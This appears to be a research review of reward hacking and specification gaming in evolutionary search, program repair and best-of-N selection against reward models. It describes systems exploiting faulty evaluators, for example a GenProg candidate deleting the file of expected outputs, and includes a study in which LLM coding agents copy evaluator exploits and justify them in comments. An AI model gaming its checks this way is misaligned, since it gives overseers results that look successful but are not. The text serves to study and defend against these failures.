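Many early examples circulated only as laboratory stories until Lehman, Clune and colleagues published first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one example from 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control networks of virtual creatures built from blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A tall creature gains speed by falling, and a tall body is much easier to evolve than coordinated limbs. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature fall and settle before measuring its speed.

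Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping and found that fixing one fault can create another. The original score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. It usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced tall towers that didn't move at all. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but they came from long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off the ground and toppled head first. As they fell, the foot of the pole, which had started lowest, swung high into the air.

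GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, is a third example. In one experiment, its fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the file, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. Every other candidate then got full marks too, so the score no longer favoured better programs.

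These accounts can't show how often evolution exploits a faulty fitness function. The collection contains only 32 anecdotes, which the organizers picked from 90 submissions as the "greatest hits". Contributors judged for themselves what was surprising. Two of the four categories, unexpected legitimate solutions and parallels with biology, don't involve faulty scores. The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues suspect that badly chosen fitness functions are the most common source of surprise in their field, but they didn't measure this.

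### Patches that pass weak tests

The program repair tool GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. It deletes pieces of the code or copies in pieces from elsewhere in the same program, favours versions that pass more tests, and stops when a version passes them all. Researchers call such a patch *plausible*, and call it *correct* only if it also removes the defect.

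GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches and found correct ones for two defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output on GenProg's own tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not what it printed. The other 18 defects had patches that gave the right output on the tests, but for 16 of them, all of those patches were incorrect.

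Nearly all the plausible patches, 104 out of 110, amounted to removing some functionality. If a feature crashes in one test and no other test uses it, deleting the feature is enough to pass. Some patches also removed security checks and created new vulnerabilities. To see how much of GenProg's success deletion could explain, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can do nothing else:

| System | How it searches | Defects attempted | Plausible patches for | Correct patches for |
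|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Deterministic search | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Deletion only | 105 | 27 | 3 |

The benchmark accounts for a little of this, because 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour, not bugs. Two correct repairs out of the other 69 would still be a poor result.

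Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects. This time it found no patches at all. The better tests had removed the exploits, and one likely reason GenProg found no real repairs is that it could rarely construct them. A later system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could construct only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) draws the same conclusion from the correct patches that two later systems found.

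The other likely reason is that the score gave GenProg almost no guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so no partial repair could score between the original program and a complete fix. GenProg therefore had both a faulty score and a hard landscape, and the faulty score had made the search look more successful than it was.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) checked repair tools' patches against tests the tools had never used. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one from the instructor and one mostly from an automatic test generator. Using the instructor's tests, GenProg found patches that passed them for 466 of the 778 versions it tried. Those patches passed a median of 75% of the tests in the other set, and an average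 of 68.7%.

The tools produced better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were about as likely to break a feature as to fix one. A student's program could fail some of the unused tests before repair, so the patch did not cause every failure.

The same study shows that a weak set of tests can lead to overfitting even without evolution. TrpAutoRepair, also called RSRepair, tries single random changes and never builds on earlier attempts. Its patches also passed a median of 75% and an average of 72.1% of the unused tests. The students overfitted to the instructor's tests too, and Smith and colleagues found that the tools did no worse than the students. The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about large software.

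### Images that fool a classifier

A learned evaluator is harder to check for gaps than a set of tests that a person can read, because its errors come from patterns in its training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolution to look for such errors in two image classifiers. One recognized handwritten digits, and the other, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes such as starfish and baseball. An image's fitness was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to a given class.

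The researchers compared two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that mutation can change it. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for each pixel. Its images start as random noise, and each pixel mutates independently. The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. This network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so a single mutation can change the whole image and easily produce symmetry or repetition.

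| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Both encodings easily fooled the digit classifier with images that people couldn't recognize as digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with the noise that the direct encoding produced, but its confidence still reached at least 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding ran for a quarter as many generations, and its images reached a median confidence similar to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs. People wouldn't have guessed the intended class of these images without being told.

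Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the indirect encoding to evolve pictures of familiar objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first guess often fitted the name a visitor had given the picture. So the search could have produced recognizable images, but a high score required only features that distinguish one class from the others. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated such a feature many times, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly.

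To evolve images for all 1,000 classes at once, Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which kept the best image so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly picked one of these images at random, mutated it, and checked the classifier's confidence in every class. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher, so an image from one class could become the ancestor of images in many others. The researchers report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results but less efficiently, so MAP-Elites didn't cause the exploits. It didn't prevent them either, as the stored images varied greatly but most classes still ended up with an unrecognizable image that scored high.

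Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the digit network by adding the fooling images to its training data as a separate class and retraining it. The network learned to reject those images, but evolution kept producing new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, while others worked only on the network they had evolved against.

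AlexNet is an old model and had no way to answer "none of these", which probably made it easier to fool than a reward model. But reward models share the underlying problem, because their developers train them mostly on ordinary answers, and a search then uses them to score answers it has selected for high scores.

The indirect encoding made larger and more coherent changes, and on photographs it reached high-scoring exploits much faster. A language model's edits are also large and coherent, which helps it cross a valley to a better solution but may also lead it to some exploits that random edits to a program would almost never produce.

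### Program evolution with language models

Users of AlphaEvolve have encountered many of these exploits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. Before the search starts, a critique agent checks the set-up for faults. The agent is a language model with a list of known reward-hacking patterns.

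The critique agent caught many common faults, but exploits still often appeared during the search. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Protecting the evaluation function wasn't enough, because the function relied on an object that the program supplied. Another mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

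The mathematicians dealt with this mostly by trial and error. They ran short experiments, repaired the score based on the results and tried again, and only later let a search run for days. The repairs could be difficult. In one exchange, a user wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible, but the score counted only whole planes, so the search got no credit for partial progress. The team suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The user replied that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all, and the team then proposed a large penalty for each missed edge.

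GenProg's tests had the same problem. A score that rewards only complete success can't guide the search, because all failing candidates score the same. Partial credit can lead the search to candidates that score higher without being any closer to a solution.

Bäuerle and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and conversations, and they don't report what share of experiments produced exploits. Their study is good evidence that exploits persist in expert use, but it doesn't show how many the critique agent prevented, because there was no comparison group without the agent.

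Even a fitness function without bugs can measure the wrong thing. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs that reconstruct the early universe's distribution of matter from its later state. Its first score was a plain average of how well the reconstruction matched the truth at each scale, from small structures to very large ones. The search found programs that were slightly better at small scales and much worse at large ones. These programs scored high but were scientifically useless, because the signal cosmologists wanted to recover is mainly at large scales.

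If the average covers ten ranges of scale and only the two largest matter, a program that loses 0.3 in each of those two and gains 0.1 in each of the other eight still raises its average by 0.02. Li and colleagues added penalties for poor matches at large scales, and report that this stopped the problem. Their final programs raised the match at the relevant scales from 0.752 to 0.924 when the search started from a standard method, and from 0.933 to 0.959 when it started from a stronger one.

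*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two different failures in one project. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache that can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers evolved short programs that decide which tokens to drop from the cache. They scored each program by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after the program had shrunk the cache.

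One mutation removed the code that limited how many tokens a program could keep. The new program kept all of them, so the model worked with its full cache and the score was artificially high. The researchers changed the evaluator to first check how many tokens a program keeps and reject any program over the limit as invalid, instead of giving it a low score.

The other failure did not break any rules. An early series of searches tested programs while discarding only 12% of the cache, and its best program scored 85.5. When the researchers discarded 25%, that program fell about 20 points behind existing methods, and at 83% it fell about 40 points behind. The original score was accurate for mild compression, but the researchers needed a program that worked under strong compression. Similarly, a software patch can pass the available tests and fail on other inputs.

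Testing at 83% was necessary but not enough. Four searches that used this stricter test but started from the old kind of program were still stuck with the old design after 500 iterations each. The researchers then chose new measurements for the programs to use and wrote a better starting program, which scored about 91.2 before any evolution. The search added only about 0.2 points. As with GenProg, correcting the score exposed a weakness in the search, but this time people made up for it. At strong compression, the final program beat the existing methods it was compared with on the original type of task, but on a test of understanding long documents it scored 0.187, against 0.264 for an older method.

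### How an exploit becomes a parent

Independent sampling can find exploits too. If one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, a search that generates 800 independent candidates has a 55% chance of producing at least one, and best-of-N will return it if its score is the highest. But the exploit has no effect on the other candidates, so a corrected verifier can still pick out the best answer without an exploit.

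In an evolutionary search, an exploit with the highest score becomes a parent, and its relatives can fill a population of 100 within about eight generations. If the exploit appears a quarter of the way through the search, much of the remaining budget may be used to revise it. Candidates that were slowly improving without the exploit are displaced and leave no descendants. Rescoring at the end can recover little of that loss, as in the online shopping experiment by Teng and colleagues.

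Inheritance also makes complicated exploits easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs two separate changes, and each appears in one candidate in 100. Independent sampling produces both together about once in 10,000 candidates. If the first change alone raises the score, an evolutionary search can find it after about 100 candidates, keep it, and find the second after about 100 more. Evolution builds up real solutions in the same way, so a search that is good at combining small improvements will also be good at exploiting several small faults in the verifier together.

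A child program can inherit an exploit without copying its parent's code. In many searches, the language model reads several successful candidates before writing a new one, and it can pick up a general approach from them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured how often this happens between coding agents. They trained small open-weight models against an evaluator with known faults until the models regularly exploited it. Other models then read programs written by these models and wrote their own for different tasks. The researchers counted an exploit only if a program contained a known technique, passed the faulty evaluator and failed a stricter one.

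The next table gives the percentage of new programs with a confirmed exploit for five of the 14 models that they tested, using the source whose exploits spread most:

| Model writing the new program | After reading 3 programs | After reading 5 | After reading 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
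| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Capability alone doesn't explain these differences. Most of the smaller models rarely picked up the exploits, perhaps because they couldn't recognize or reproduce them, but GPT-5.5 is a strong model and its rate was also close to zero. With a second source model, which exploited the evaluator in a different way, no target's rate exceeded 28%. Although GPT-5.5 rarely produced an exploit on its first attempt, it did so in up to about 30% of cases, depending on the source, when its first program failed and it received the error report. Evolutionary searches often ask a model to revise a failed program, so this result may be more relevant to them than the first-attempt rate.

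### When exploits spread or die out

Hu and colleagues also tested whether exploits persist after their original source is gone. They arranged models in a chain, and each model read the previous model's programs that had passed the faulty evaluator. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually diluted the exploits. On hard tasks, which the model could solve honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, they became more common from one step to the next. The comments justifying the exploits in these chains also became more frequent and more persuasive, although nobody had selected for that.

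A short calculation explains why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing programs, and suppose it is small. A model that reads k of these programs sees exactly one exploit with a probability of about kx. It then produces an exploit of its own with probability θ. Without any exploits to read, it writes a passing program with probability u. The share of exploits at the next step is therefore about

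x × kθ / u

Exploits spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less than 1. Suppose a model reads five programs (k = 5) and, when one of them contains an exploit, copies it 10% of the time (θ = 0.1). If the model passes 80% of tasks without exploits (u = 0.8), kθ/u is about 0.6 and the exploits disappear. If it passes only 25%, kθ/u is 2, and the exploits' share doubles at each step while they remain rare.

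The formula assumes that the model reads a random selection of passing programs and never invents an exploit itself. Neither assumption is likely to hold in an evolutionary search. Selection by score would favour an exploit that scores higher than legitimate but imperfect programs, so the exploit could spread even when this factor is below 1. The chains also didn't rank passing programs, and their original source came from models that the researchers had trained to exploit the evaluator. The percentages therefore can't be read as rates for AlphaEvolve or similar systems.

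Review reduced the spread of exploits in these experiments. When Hu and colleagues asked models to check their own programs for exploits, every model produced fewer, though most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Missed exploits and rejected solutions both affect the growth factor. If a reviewer lets through 20% of exploits and 80% of genuine solutions, it cuts a factor of 2 to 0.5, and the exploits die out. If it lets through only 30% of genuine solutions, the factor is still about 1.3, and the exploits keep spreading.

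## Best-of-N against a reward model and limits on selection pressure

Best-of-N samples candidates independently, so an exploit of the reward model can't spread from one to the next. A single exploit can still be selected if it scores highest, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. True quality therefore often rises with N at first and then falls. Most proposed remedies weaken the preference for the highest-scoring candidate.

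### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a language model produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and 30% of its other answers are correct. The reward model scores every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one, but it scores exploits highest of all. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no exploit:

accuracy = 0.999^N × (1 − 0.7^N)

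| N | Chance of no exploit | Chance of a correct answer, given no exploit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 100.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 100.0% | 37% |

After about 16 samples, each further sample adds almost no benefit but the same small risk of an exploit. If exploits were ten times rarer, the best N would rise only from 16 to 23, but accuracy at 1,000 samples would still be 90%.

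A standard test of the reward model would barely detect this fault. The reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 99.86% of the time. But best-of-N with a large N depends on the few highest-scoring answers, which have almost no effect on that percentage.

When a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, accuracy levels off instead of declining as the number of draws grows. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that draws answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The procedure then needs 3.3 draws on average, and the accepted answer is correct 89% of the time. If only 1% of answers are correct, the accepted answer is correct 15% of the time. Raising the limit on the number of draws doesn't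 change either accuracy, because the procedure treats all accepted answers equally.

In a study of best-of-N selection for robot actions, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit reported by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). When unit tests are used to select programs, wrong programs that pass the tests limit the benefit of drawing more samples.

### Measuring the decline

Researchers often measure how far selection has moved from the base model's ordinary behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each answer, they divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability under the model alone and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that best-of-N returns. For N independent samples it is at most

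log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the divergence, rank all answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. Best-of-N makes an answer at position u about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The average of log u over the returned answers is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. It is smaller if a few answers are very common. If a model gives one of two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

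The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so best-of-N moves away from the base model slowly as N grows. It also can't make any single answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track the rise and fall of true quality. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They selected answers with a proxy and measured their quality with the large "gold" model. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

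gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and an unselected answer averages zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The formula describes a slow decline, in which the gold score returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaked. A search that peaks at 100 samples would therefore need about 5 million to lose all its gains. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

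Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't explain these results, because the breeder's equation would then apply and true quality would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that some other kind of error must be present.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of selection to the reward model's training data. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

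σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of these 2M answers has a limited lead over the average. The data contain no information about any other answers.

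Real reward models do generalize to answers outside their training data, but the same shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. This shape suggests letting K grow with log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, the sample size should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. However, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

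### Conditions for a decline

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask when a decline in true quality is inevitable. They assume independent samples and bounded true quality, and replace each proxy score with its percentile among ordinary answers. As N grows, best-of-N concentrates on the highest percentiles, so the eventual result depends on the quality of the answers at the very top. If these are worse than the answers just below them, true quality must eventually fall. It doesn't fall if quality keeps rising with the score all the way up, so a decline is inevitable only for reward models that misrank the top answers.

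Their main theorem states that the average quality of the selected answer has at most one turning point as N changes, however true quality varies with the proxy score. This is too general. Suppose answers are good only if they fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 40 and 99% with 5,000. The claim does hold if average quality at each proxy score rises and then falls once as the score increases, as in the example with exploits.

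Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and study a decline in true quality that can happen even if the error is independent of it. They look at answers whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. This resembles best-of-N, where the winning score rises with N. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

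If true quality and the errors in the proxy score are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, answers with a proxy score above 10 have an average true quality of about 5. Now suppose true quality is distributed as before, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Answers scoring above 10 then have an average true quality of only about 0.2, and those scoring above 100 average about 0.02. Nearly all the highest scores result from very large errors, so these scores are almost no evidence of quality.

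Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality returns to the base model's level if the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than quality's. The proof uses a slightly stricter definition of heavy tails. If the error is independent of quality but its tail is lighter than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

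The error's independence from true quality matters as much as its tails. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. These errors average zero and have light tails, yet the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers, and average quality falls back to the base level.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared light-tailed. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, though a test on random text was ambiguous. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and quality, not heavy tails, explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. This is plausible, but a sample of 16,000 texts can't rule out rarer extreme scores.

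Kwa and colleagues suggest using a bounded reward function to protect against heavy tails when training with a divergence penalty. Squeezing the scores into a fixed range would not protect best-of-N if it preserved their order, because best-of-N uses only the order.

### Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

*Soft best-of-N* scores N independent answers and picks one at random, with chances proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. This is Boltzmann selection applied once, to choose the output instead of parents. Noisy re-scoring produces a similar tilt towards high scores unintentionally.

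To see its effect, suppose that wrong answers in the earlier example score 0.3, correct ones 0.9, and exploits either 1 or 2. With a very large sample, soft best-of-N returns the following:

| λ | Correct answers, if exploits score 1 | Exploits, if they score 1 | Exploits, if they score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.6% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 0.9% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% |

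For a fixed λ, the risk levels off at these values as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N would almost always return an exploit. But the right λ depends on how far exploits outscore correct answers. The chance of selection grows exponentially with the score, so at λ = 10 an exploit that scores 1 is nearly harmless, while one that scores 2 is selected essentially every time.

Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which samples a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. In theory, an exponential tilt over all possible answers gives the highest average proxy score for a given divergence. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 more divergence than the tilt to reach the same average score.

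This doesn't make Best-of-Poisson safer against exploits. In the original example, it is correct 94% of the time with an average of ten samples, compared with 96% for exactly ten, because it sometimes draws very few. Its practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, so a designer can finely adjust the selection pressure with one setting.

*HedgeTune* chooses the setting for any of these methods:

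1. The designer collects a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores.
2. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. It calculates how a small increase in N, λ or μ would change the average true score of the returned answer.
4. It picks the setting at which this change is zero.

For soft best-of-N, this means raising λ until a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher true quality among the returned answers.

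Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after making the proxy wrong for the highest-scoring answers. When the proxy was wrong for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, from about 50 samples onward. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where the true reward from best-of-N peaked and then fell, tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and stayed there. Where the proxy always disagreed with the true reward, the best λ was zero.

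HedgeTune's main cost is obtaining the true scores, which may come from people or from a more expensive model. Rare exploits make calibration difficult. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then have no evidence for limiting N. It also sets one level of selection pressure for all prompts, although the best level may differ between them.

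### Pessimism and coverage

*Inference-time pessimism* also selects at random, but its preference for high scores grows linearly instead of exponentially. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive it from an analysis of how far best-of-N can fall short of a good target policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, their limit on the shortfall is

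C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The quantity ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. The first part shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second grows because best-of-N can make the most overrated answers up to N times as likely.

*Coverage*, written C, measures how much more often the target policy gives its answers than the base model does. If the target policy gives only correct answers, in the base model's own proportions, C is one divided by the share of the base model's answers that are correct. C is 3.3 when 30% are correct and 1,000 when 0.1% are. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that selects among independent samples falls short of the target policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). A better selection method therefore can't fully compensate for an inaccurate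 reward model on questions that the base model rarely answers well.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The language model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each answer a weight of (score − t)/β, or zero if its score is below t. It chooses the threshold t so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra, unselected answer.

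A smaller β means stronger selection. In the example with exploits, β = 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.57. Exploits that score 1 then make up 0.4% of the returned answers. Exploits that score 2 make up 1.4%, compared with 99.5% for soft best-of-N at λ = 10. These shares stay the same as N grows.

With the ideal β, the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, while best-of-N can fail to do so for every choice of N. But the ideal β depends on ε and C, which the designer usually doesn't know. For any fixed β, performance still won't fall below a certain level, however large N becomes.

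Huang and colleagues compared the methods with up to 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The numbers are percentage gains in accuracy over a single answer:

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
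| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best N. It shows that pessimism can prevent a large loss, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues suggest a reason it might not, since their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

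### Caution towards unfamiliar answers

Pessimism limits how far selection can move from the base model, regardless of the individual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Their method, *caution*, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

A reward model converts each answer into internal features before it produces a score. The researchers train a second, smaller network to predict these features for the language model's ordinary answers. Its predictions are usually accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The search then returns the answer with the highest value of

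proxy score − λ × prediction error

Training the predictor requires typical prompts and answers but no quality labels. At inference time, the penalty takes about as much compute as the proxy score.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the best N and at N = 512:

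| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, searching with the penalty alone gave better answers than combining it with the reward model's score. This suggests that familiarity helps avoid bad answers, but also that this reward model was a poor guide on those tests.

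Part of the benefit of caution may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer without the required final line, while caution favoured a short, correct answer that had it. A simple format check might catch some of the same errors, but the case study can't show how many.

The penalty also depends on the predictor being imperfect. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but gave less protection, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. With features from a random network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

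Caution can't detect an exploit that looks typical, and it can reject a good answer that looks unusual. Rejecting unusual answers is a bigger problem in a search for new algorithms than in school mathematics, because the best solution may be unlike anything the model normally writes.

### Robot actions and faulty safety filters

The robot study by Khattar and colleagues shows that gentler selection helps with some verifier errors more than others. They used a model that converts camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each. The robot carried out the start of the sequence with the highest combined score for safety and progress, then the process repeated.

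The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator. In some tests the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly, and in others the predicted positions of objects contained random noise of about 10 cm. Robots in another, accurate simulation then carried out the chosen actions. Each entry in the next table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task safely, followed by the percentage with a safety violation:

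| Simulator error | Best of 75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7, 7.8 | 53.0, 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8, 9.5 | 52.2, 7.2 |
| Noisy positions | 44.5, 9.8 | 45.8, 8.2 |

Without selection, the figures were 43.8 and 10.3. Soft selection helped most when the simulated arm moved incorrectly, and only slightly when positions were noisy. The small gain under noise makes sense if the noise was close to the simple case where the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, because random selection then mainly discards useful information.

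Even the larger gains are tentative. With 600 runs per setting, a difference of about 4 points is only one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The table also shows the best of four soft settings for each error, which introduces another winner's curse and biases the reported gains upward.

Across all tasks and simulator errors, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, so the study doesn't show that large samples are generally harmful. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. The clear declines occurred in tasks that the researchers chose because they showed the effect. In one, where the robot hands over a drink, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, in ten runs each.

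A strict safety rule didn't solve the problem. The researchers reanalysed saved decisions under noisy positions, considering only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe action rose from 95 to 161. In every case, the simulator had wrongly predicted that the action was safe.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse the same problem for language models. In their setup, a learned filter removes answers it classifies as unsafe, and best-of-N returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If 1% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-N returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500.

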